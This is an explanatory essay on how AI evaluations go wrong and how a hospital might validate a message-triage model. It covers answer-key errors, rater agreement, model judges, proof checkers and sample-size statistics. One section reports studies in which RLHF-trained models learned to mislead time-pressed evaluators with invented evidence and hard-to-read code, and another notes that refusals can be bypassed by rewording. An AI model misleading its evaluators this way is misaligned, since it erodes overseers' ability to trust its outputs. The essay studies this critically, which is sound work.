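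The scores on SWE-bench Pro also support this. Models had reached 80.3% before the audit. If 30% of the problems were broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, either because those tests were too weak or because the models produced details that the description left out.

One way to find errors in an answer key with little effort is to recheck the cases where several good models disagree with it. The hospital should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the models agree with the key, because checking only disagreements misses labels that are wrong in the same way as the models.

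### Disagreement between experts

Rechecking assumes that the experts would settle on one answer. To measure how far they do, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed between raters, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all their ratings at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

Suppose two nurses label 100 messages. Both choose urgent for 5 and routine for 85, and they disagree on 10, so the observed disagreement Dₒ is 0.10. Of their 200 labels, 20 are urgent and 180 are routine. Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × 20 × 180/(200 × 199) ≈ 0.18, which gives a Krippendorff's α of about 0.45. If they had agreed on 45 urgent and 45 routine messages instead, α would be 0.80. The nurses agree on 90% of messages in both cases, but when nearly all the messages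 are routine, most of that agreement could be due to chance.

Goldfarb and colleagues wanted an alpha of at least 0.67 before they would rely on a standard for judging AI answers about the news. Two experts applied each finished standard separately:

| Question | α | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of six types is this source? | 0.83 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Is the outlet state-controlled? | 0.69 | 0.52–0.83 |
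| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.60–0.83 |
| Which way does a non-neutral answer lean, if either? | 0.65 | 0.51–0.78 |

Only the first result is clearly above the threshold. These experts also had standards that others had spent a long time refining. Agreement can be far lower on looser questions. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), three annotators picked the better of two sets of research ideas, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.24. Their pooled choices still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the main evaluation. Pooling can't correct a mistake that most raters share, but if their errors are unrelated, it can make a key good enough to rank models even when many of its individual verdicts are doubtful.

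A low alpha doesn't show why people disagree, so the hospital could start by having each nurse relabel some of her own messages a month later, without seeing her earlier labels. If she contradicts herself about as often as she contradicts her colleague, the criterion is probably vague or the work careless. If both nurses are consistent but differ from each other, someone should ask them why. One nurse may have counted a symptom from "yesterday" as current while the other did not, in which case a clearer rule should raise agreement on new messages.

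The nurses may also read the rule the same way and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism". Rewriting the rule can end such a disagreement only by choosing a side. Goldfarb and colleagues admit that their key hides this kind of ambiguity because it has one label per item, and that an equally qualified panel might have produced a different key.

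The hospital could mark some messages as "either label acceptable" and leave them out of the main score. Suppose instead that 10% of messages are disputed and the hospital settles each one by vote. A model that always gives a defensible label but agrees with the vote on only half of the disputed messages would score 95%. Another model could score 97% just by agreeing with the vote more often.

### Approval of plausible wrong answers

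Experts can also agree on a wrong answer, especially if it is persuasive. Training may make answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns to imitate people's ratings, so if people give high ratings to answers that only look right, the language model can learn to produce them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved wrong outputs from two small language models. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and were paid more for correct verdicts. The researchers could count the mistaken approvals because they knew the right answers.

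| Task | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly increased how often the outputs were correct. The question-answering model became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which wrong programs often passed.

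ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* has since criticised the training setup, pointing out that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage. The language model saw only a short opening section, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer. The model could therefore only learn to sound right. When the critics gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did this for only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people.

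The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it leaves the evidence about the evaluators mostly intact. However the model learned to argue well, evaluators under time pressure approved around two thirds of its wrong answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect from another RLHF experiment. Evaluators gave top ratings more often, but vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead also became more common.

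A model's wrong answers can mislead specialists with relevant training too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

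The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the apparent support. A physician who already doubted her answer may have been more likely to see a citation as supportive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A tester needs to know how often reviewers give up a right answer when the model is wrong, because a reviewer's job is to catch the model's mistakes. Rates calculated over all answers can look much more reassuring. In the skin study, 23 of all 736 answers (3%) went from right to wrong, but physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong (35%). *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a pathology trial in which accuracy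 fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations, but that figure also covers all observations, including the many where the advice may have been right.

### Reducing false approval

A possible remedy is to show reviewers the case both for and against an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried this with science and mathematics problems too hard for the participants to solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The last column is calculated from the accuracies they report.

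| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. But each condition had only 25 people, who saw four wrong answers each, so a difference of six points could easily be chance. Even in the best condition, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Balanced arguments may help a little, but they can't replace the ability to check an answer.

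Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the model's. This is a sensible precaution, but the physicians in the skin study did this, and some still abandoned correct answers.

A more dependable step is to measure how often reviewers are fooled. The hospital could plant replies it knows to be bad among the drafts that nurses review. Suppose the nurses approve 98% of the good planted replies and 50% of the bad ones, and 90% of the model's real replies. If p is the true share of good replies, then

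0.98p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.90

so p is about 83%, not 90%. The correction assumes that the model's own mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones, and they may be harder. Wen and colleagues found a gap of this kind with an automatic detector. It was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, and little better than guessing on their own models.

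### Solutions nobody foresaw

Many of the faulty programming tests checked for details of the one solution their writers had in mind. In one problem from SWE-bench Verified, a date form crashed when someone entered an enormous year. According to the description, a repair only had to stop the crash, but the tests also required the form to return exactly the text "0-0-0". A repair that returned whatever the user had typed, as the form already did with other invalid dates, also stopped the crash but failed the tests.

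Dan and colleagues call a problem valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. Nobody can list all those solutions, so the team approximated the check. One engineer rewrote a problem's instructions, then a second engineer, who had seen neither the original problem nor its solution, wrote a repair from the new text. The rewritten problem went into the set only if that repair passed.

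This is a good way to detect grossly unfair tests, but it samples only one solution. If a problem's tests reject 30% of correct repairs, one engineer's correct repair still passes 70% of the time. Three independent correct repairs would all pass only 34% of the time, but they would take three times as much work. Engineers with similar training may also make the same unstated assumptions, which would make their three repairs less informative than independent ones.

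Rubrics can have the same fault. Suppose a nurse had written "gives the number of the out-of-hours pharmacy" as a criterion for replies to the patient with no insulin. A reply that arranged a delivery from the hospital's own pharmacy would lose the points, although it might serve the patient better. Her actual criterion, "tells the patient how to get insulin today", covers both replies because it describes the result without prescribing the means.

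A correct solution is harder to define when even experts don't know what a better answer would look like. A nurse can judge a reply that is as good as hers, or slightly better. If a model recommended something no nurse would have thought of, she might mark it wrong because it was unfamiliar, or approve it because the argument sounded good. The studies of false approval suggest that she couldn't reliably tell from the text alone whether the recommendation was good.

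### Features that people can't see

A model may also reach a familiar answer by using information that people can't perceive. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye. It could tell men's eyes from women's with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, and eye doctors had not known this was possible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with scores of 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists can't do this, and the researchers found no simple explanation for how the networks did.

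A doctor who reviews such a model's diagnoses can't tell whether it used one of these features. Even if she could, she shouldn't forbid a feature just because she can't see it herself, since a faint texture that appears in lung tissue a year before a tumour becomes visible would be very valuable. The network that could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from had also picked up a real feature, but using it to predict pneumonia failed at other hospitals.

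Whether a feature is legitimate therefore depends partly on whether its connection with the right answer will hold where people use the model. The texture would meet this condition if the disease itself caused it, but the hospital of origin does not.

Testers also need to know whether a feature the model relies on is connected with the disease or only with the label. Suppose doctors reading medical images have often missed a disease in one group of patients. A model that can recognise the group will learn to predict "healthy" for its members, and this will raise its score against the doctors' labels. More labels from the same doctors would repeat the error, so the tester needs evidence that doesn't depend on their reading of the image, such as a biopsy.

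Sometimes a model should not use a feature even though it is accurate and stable. A hospital may decide that two patients with the same symptoms must get the same priority whatever their race, even if using race would slightly improve average accuracy. Someone has to set this requirement, because it can't be derived from accuracy.

Suppose the hospital's message model labels a message urgent for no reason a nurse can find, and someone notices that the model reacts to typing errors. Patients with dangerously low blood sugar may type badly, which would make the errors a real warning sign. At the second hospital, however, many patients may write in a language they are still learning. The hospital could check blood sugar records for patients whose messages contain many errors, then test at the second hospital whether the model labels healthy patients urgent because of the same errors. Whatever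 the results, it might decide that patients should not be seen sooner because they write less well.

### Relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing, a software-testing technique, can find errors even when the tester doesn't know the correct output. The tester changes an input and checks a relation that must hold between the two outputs. For example, someone testing a program that calculates sines may not know the sine of 1.234, but knows that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. If the program's results for 1.234 and π − 1.234 differ by more than a small rounding error, at least one of them is wrong.

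The hospital's timestamp test is of this kind, so it avoids most disputes about the key. Someone still has to judge when the relation should hold. The hospital had to add an exception for messages that mention the time, and might not have thought of it. Relations can also prove a model wrong but not right, because a wrong model can still satisfy them. A program that returned 0 for every sine, for example, would satisfy the equation.

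### Later outcomes

For some tasks, later events show which answer was correct. The hospital could look up which patients needed emergency treatment within two days of writing. These records don't depend on how persuasive a model's explanation was, and they could confirm a warning sign that no nurse had recognised.

Recorded outcomes can still mislead, because the model's label affects what happens next. Suppose the model labels a message urgent, a nurse calls, and the patient gets treatment that prevents a heart attack. The record then shows no heart attack, and the label looks like a false alarm. If the model wrongly labels a message routine and the patient goes to another hospital, the record shows no emergency, and the label looks right. Staff routines affect the kidney data in a similar way, since doctors can miss an injury if nobody measures the patient's creatinine.

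The hospital could call back a random sample of patients whose messages the model labelled routine. This would help with the missing records but would not remove the effect of treatment. If the hospital had data from a period before staff acted on the model's labels, it could compare the labels with outcomes from that period.

Outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose 5% of patients who write "my chest feels tight" have a serious problem. If the hospital labels all their messages urgent, 95% of those labels will look unnecessary afterwards, although every one may have been right. The hospital can learn from outcomes that the risk is 5%, but its managers still have to decide whether that is high enough to call a message urgent. Some outcomes also come too late to guide development. The researchers who predicted ten-year survival in prostate cancer had old records, but anyone studying a new treatment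 would have to wait ten years.

### Critiques and verdicts from other models

A second language model can check outputs much faster than people can. Dunivin and colleagues used one to improve their search of Apache emails, but the checking still depended on people. For two kinds of argument, the checking model needed warnings about particular errors as well as the researcher's descriptions of the recurring mistakes.

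With this guidance, the model rejected 57% of the marks for arguments about mentors, compared with the researcher's 53%, and 12% of the marks for arguments about following rules, compared with the researcher's 20%. It also tended to reject a mark if any of the reasons given for it was bad, even when another was good. The instructions had to state twice that a bad reason doesn't cancel a good one, and the model still sometimes got this wrong. The human standard was also not fully independent, because the researcher had read the first model's reasons while judging its marks, which Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge could have influenced the judgements.

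Critiques are most useful when they point to something a person can verify, such as a line of code that crashes or a quotation that isn't in the source. A critique that only gives a general opinion leaves the reviewer choosing between two persuasive texts.

Developers also use models as judges in place of humans. They calibrate a judge by adjusting it until its verdicts match those of experts, then check the match on new cases. Goldfarb and colleagues' calibrated judge had an F1 of 0.86 against the experts' agreed labels on neutrality, and 0.81 on types of source. They kept the standards fixed during calibration and adjusted only the judge. A calibrated judge reproduces the panel's judgement more cheaply, including its mistakes. If the panel is wrong about 5% of cases, a perfectly calibrated judge is wrong about the same 5%, and its verdicts favour models that share the error.

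Without calibration, model judges can be poor at matching human choices. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with developers who had picked the better of two pieces of code while working. The best judge for each kind of task matched the developers in 56% to 68% of cases, while guessing would match 50%. Those figures exclude cases in which the judge changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two pieces. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, matched developers on 68% of code completions with such cases excluded, but on only 56% with them included.

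The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Some of the gap also exists because developers want different things, so probably no person or model could have scored perfectly. On 30 shared examples per task, the majority view of human annotators matched the original developer's choice in 67% to 83% of cases.

Plausible explanations mislead model judges as well as people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. The models rejected more of the wrong answers when told to decide conservatively or to answer the question themselves first, but the effect varied greatly between models. A team that uses a model judge therefore needs to plant wrong answers and measure how many the judge approves, as it would for a nurse judging the answers, and to repeat the measurement when it changes the judge.

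### Proof checkers

Mathematics has a much stronger oracle in proof checkers such as Lean, which are programs that test every step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed logical rules. The result doesn't depend on whether the argument is persuasive, or whether a person could have found it or understands it.

In 2026, AI systems used proof checkers on major open problems. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes one case from December. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved transformation) on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. An Anthropic model proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample, and proof checkers accepted the formal version.

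The checker guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. If someone had left out the words "infinite-dimensional", any operator on a one-dimensional space would be a counterexample, because such a space has only the two trivial subspaces. The checker would correctly accept a proof of a few lines, since the altered statement is true, but the proof would not address the problem mathematicians cared about.

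Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, since the statement may take a page and the proof hundreds. Mathematicians can test the statement as the hospital tests its requirements, for instance by checking that the one-dimensional example doesn't satisfy it. They also have to check the definitions it relies on, because a mistake in the formal definition of "subspace" could make the statement wrong just as a missing word could.

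The programming tests had this weakness too. The computer ran them exactly as written, but people had made errors in writing them. A formal proof could cover some of the hospital's requirements. For example, if the model is small enough, a program may be able to prove that changing the timestamp never changes the label of any message up to a certain length. But nobody has a formal definition of "this patient needs help today", so the hospital still needs nurses to judge that, and needs to know how often they are wrong.

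## Deciding from the results and keeping the set useful

Suppose the hospital runs several candidate models on the set. If it picks the model with the most right answers, its choice will depend on how many cases of each kind someone happened to write. With 900 timestamp cases and 100 danger-sign cases, a model that fails every danger-sign case can still score 90%.

A table of results should therefore have a row for each requirement, with any average below them. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also recommend rating how severe each kind of failure would be once the model is in use.

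The hospital should write down which failures rule a model out before it sees any results, so that nobody loosens the limits to pass a model they favour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends specifying in advance the kinds of harm, the failure rates the test should detect, the sampling method and the decision rule.

The hospital should also run the tests on a model it knows to be bad, such as one that uses only the sending time. If that model passes, another model's pass is weak evidence that it is good. Kaur calls a known bad model used this way a positive control, and says that AI laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

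### No failures in 300 cases

A model that passes all 300 cases for a requirement may still fail sometimes in use. If its true failure rate is p and the n cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in n independent test cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 300 cases, that is about 1%. This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

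The usual formula for a standard error, √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the share of cases passed and n is the number of cases, gives zero when a model passes every case. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for small sets, such as the Wilson interval, which still has a sensible width when every case passes. By the exact formula given earlier, passing all 20 of 20 cases is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

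The number of cases needed depends on the stakes. Kaur describes someone who thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and who sees using the worse model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That person should want a test with no failures to shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 cases. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 cases with no failures, so a team worried about such rare failures needs other evidence too.

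Comparing two models can also take more cases than checking one. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 0.5% failure rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises testing both models on the same cases and analysing the difference on each one, which helps most when the models tend to do badly on the same cases.

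### Why 200 cases can count as three

The rule of three assumes independent cases. Suppose the hospital fills the template "I have {symptom} and I feel {feeling}" in 200 ways. The model may pass or fail nearly all 200 depending on whether it handles the sentence pattern correctly, in which case the results are closer to one observation about that pattern than to 200 observations about patients.

A standard correction divides the number of cases by the design effect:

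effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ρ = 0.3, 200 cases are worth the following:

| How the hospital made the 200 cases | Effective number |
| --- | --- |
| 200 templates, one case each | 200 |
| 20 templates, 10 cases each | 54 |
| 4 templates, 50 cases each | 13 |
| 1 template, 200 cases | 3 |

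These are approximations, and with only one template the hospital couldn't estimate ρ, because it would have no other template to compare it with. Writing 20 more templates would help much more than filling in the first one another 1,000 times.

Miller recalculated the standard error for a reading test that asks many questions about each passage and got three times the naive figure, which treats the questions as independent. Several messages from one patient cause the same problem, as do several answers to one prompt. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which counted only the prompts that produced a harmful response, 4 out of 328. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers could estimate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response (0.3% to 3.1%) but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

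### The inputs that the result covers

Even 300 independent cases support a claim only about the kind of input they represent. If all 300 are adults' messages about chest pain, the model could fail on every message about a feverish baby without changing the result. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

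If the set covers the right kinds of input in the wrong proportions, the tester can reweight the results, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes. Suppose a model misses 10% of urgent messages by day and 1% by night, and the test has equal numbers of day and night urgent messages. The unweighted miss rate is 5.5%. If 80% of real urgent messages arrive by day, the expected miss rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. Reweighting can't help with a kind of message that the set lacks.

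### Choosing between models with DomainBed's three methods

If held-out accuracy is a poor guide to performance in a new domain, the hospital needs another way to choose between models. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways to choose, using DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that each span several domains.

1. Training-domain validation holds back part of the data from each training domain, pools these parts and picks the model that scores best on them. It assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
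2. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with the same settings several times, leaving out a different domain each time, and averages the accuracy on the domains left out. The developer then retrains on all the domains with the best settings. This assumes that the new domain differs from the old ones much as they differ from each other.
3. Test-domain validation, or the oracle, picks the model using labelled data from the new domain itself.

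"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" used DomainBed to compare plain training, which minimises the average error on all the training data, with methods designed to help models cope with new domains. The final version, published in 2021, covered seven datasets and 14 methods, including plain training. The table gives accuracy in the new domain. CORAL, which makes the features a network extracts statistically similar across domains, had the highest average under all three ways of selecting a model. IRM, another of the methods, looks for features whose relation to the right answer is the same in every domain.

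| Selection method | Plain training, average | CORAL, average | Plain training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-domain | 66.6% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2% | 65.0% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Oracle | 68.7% | 69.2% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat plain training by more than one point. That holds for the first and third selection methods, but CORAL led by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out selection. They found none of the improvements statistically significant.

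The coloured digits are the closest of the seven datasets to the hospital's problem, because the link between colour and the right answer changes between domains, as the link between sending time and the right answer does. On the digits, IRM beat plain training by about ten points when the researchers chose the settings with data from the new domain, but by only half a point when they used training-domain validation. This fits Teney and colleagues' suggestion that choosing by held-out score favours models that rely on a shortcut. The coloured digits also account for more than half of the gap between the first two selection methods, so the averages are weak evidence that leaving a domain out is generally worse.

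Later work has mostly supported the case for plain training. *ERM++* (2023) improved the training length and starting parameters, among other things, and outperformed the best specialised methods of the time. Progress on model selection has been more mixed. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) altered validation images to imitate changes of domain, and models chosen this way averaged more than 98% of the oracle's performance. This presumably works only when the alterations resemble the real change.

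Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, combined the first two DomainBed methods into one rule. It shortlisted the 16 best of 64 settings by training-domain validation, then chose the one with the best combination of high and even accuracy across left-out domains. Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets and froze it before testing it on two others. The rule gained an average of 0.1 points over training-domain validation, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. It did worse in nine of the 14 new domains, although the settings it chose had looked more robust on the training domains in all 14 cases.

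The hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by labelling a few hundred messages from the second hospital and using them to choose the model. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends this as realistic, since few people would deploy a model without trying it on some data from the new domain. *HAROOD* (2025) objects that it leaks information about the test domain and makes the reported scores too optimistic. Both points are sound, and the hospital can address both by choosing the model with one batch of messages and reporting its performance on another.

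### The cost of reusing a set

Suppose 20 models would each pass 80% of all possible cases, and the hospital tests them on the same 100. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 87%, though the model that gets it is no better than the others. On 100 new cases, it should score about 80%. With 1,000 cases, the best score would on average be about 82%, so the gap between the best score and the true pass rate is smaller with larger sets. The gap would also be smaller if the models shared many mistakes.

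Reusing the set also makes a pass mark less reliable. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without failing. If the hospital tries 20 such models, again with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

DomainBed limited how much developers could tune a model to the new domain by letting them check the model's score on that domain only once for each of 20 hyperparameter settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also suggest adding random noise to each score before developers see it, so that they can't tune a model to small differences.

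A final test set avoids this kind of luck, but the first hospital also rewrote its requirements after reading messages from the second, so the project may now suit the second hospital's patients unusually well. Fresh messages from the second hospital will show whether the model works there, but the first hospital will need messages from a third to find out whether it works more widely. One extra hospital is only one example of a new domain, much as 200 cases from one template are mostly evidence about that template.

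### Keeping the set useful

A validation set becomes less useful as developers learn its contents, but replacing every case makes it impossible to track progress between rounds. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of their cases from one round to the next and refresh the rest. They lock the stable part before each run so that nobody can adjust it to a model's results. They publish their standards but keep the cases private to stop AI companies from optimising for those cases.

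Published cases can also end up in training data by accident, since developers collect text from the web. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST started an evaluation programme that keeps its datasets from developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. If the hospital tests a model that runs on another company's servers, that company receives the inputs, so even a private set isn't fully private.

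The refreshed part can help detect leakage. Suppose a new model passes 96% of the stable cases and 85% of the fresh ones. The fresh cases may be harder, so the hospital should also run a model it trained before the stable cases could have leaked. If the older model does equally well on both parts, leakage is the likelier explanation, and the hospital should retire the stable cases. Cases that every model passes no longer help the hospital choose between models, but they can still reveal when an update breaks something.

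Zhou points out that a product's behaviour can change even if its own code hasn't, because a company may release a new version of its language model or someone may edit the instructions or reference documents. The hospital should rerun the set after any such change, and also when the use changes, for instance if the second hospital opens a daytime emergency line and its urgent messages start arriving mostly at night.

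### Training on failed tests

If a model is trained on a test case it failed, the case may no longer test the behaviour, because the model may pass by recognising the wording. Kaur describes this problem in models that refuse harmful requests. A model may have learned to refuse only a particular wording, so people can get around it by putting the request in the past tense or in another language.

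Suppose the hospital trains its model on the 20 urgent messages that begin "Sorry to bother you", six of which the model had labelled routine. The hospital then writes three new groups of messages and runs both versions of the model on them.

| Messages | Wrong before training | Wrong after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 20 training messages | 6 | 0 |
| 60 new urgent messages with the same phrase | 17 | 1 |
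| 60 new urgent messages with other polite openings, such as "I know you're busy" | 19 | 16 |
| 60 new routine messages with polite openings | 1 | 2 |

The model has learned to handle one phrase but has barely improved on politeness in general. Someone who saw only the first two rows would have concluded that the training had worked. The last row is a check for overcorrection.

The hospital could next train on thirty polite openings and test on ten others. It has to divide the openings before it writes the messages, because a random split of finished messages would put the same openings in both the training and test sets.

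### The hospital's decision

The hospital compares three models on validation messages from the second hospital. One is the original. Another was trained further on data that included polite messages and messages where the danger sign comes late. The third had the same further training, but it doesn't receive the sending time, and it raises an alarm at a lower estimated risk. The second hospital gets about 80 messages a day. Of these, 20 are urgent, and half of those arrive in the daytime. Its nurses have time for about seven unnecessary calls a day, or 12% of the routine messages.

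The managers fixed the limits in the second column before anyone ran the models.

| Result | Ruled out if | Original | Retrained | Retrained, no sending time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent day messages missed (of 150) | More than 4 | 72 | 13 | 2 |
| Urgent night messages missed (of 150) | More than 4 | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| Labels changed by a new timestamp (of 300) | Any | 81 | 17 | 0 |
| Urgent messages labelled routine after adding a danger sign (of 300) | Any | 9 | 0 | 0 |
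| Ambiguous messages with a danger sign labelled routine (of 100) | More than 5 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Urgent messages labelled routine after adding a new polite opening or moving the danger sign (of 120) | More than 2 | 38 | 2 | 1 |
| Routine messages labelled urgent | More than 12% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall accuracy | Not used | 88% | 95% | 92% |

The second model has the highest accuracy, but its daytime misses and its reaction to timestamps rule it out. It would save the nurses about three unnecessary calls a day compared with the third model, but it would miss about one emergency a day, while the third would miss about one every four days. The managers consider the extra calls well worth making to avoid those misses.

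The third model is the only one within every limit. Its zero in the timestamp row is weak evidence that it doesn't depend on the time, because it never receives the timestamp and might still infer the time from the text. Its equal numbers of misses by day and by night are better evidence.

The hospital then runs the third model on its final test set, which includes 400 urgent day messages and 400 urgent night messages from the second hospital, each from a different patient. The managers had allowed up to six misses in each group, the most that would still rule out a miss rate of 3% at 95% confidence. The model misses four day messages and five night messages, so it meets the 97% requirement.

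The model does worse on 200 urgent messages from a third hospital, where it misses 13 (6.5%). Nine of the 13 were messages relatives wrote on a patient's behalf, such as "Mum isn't making sense today".

The managers decide to use the model at the second hospital, but only to put messages in order. Nine misses in 800 would mean one missed emergency every four or five days, and the true rate could be about twice as high, so every message labelled routine must still be read by a nurse within four hours. They don't approve the model for the third hospital. They add its 200 messages to the validation set, along with a new requirement about relatives. Before they approve a later version for other hospitals, they will need a final test set from a fourth hospital.
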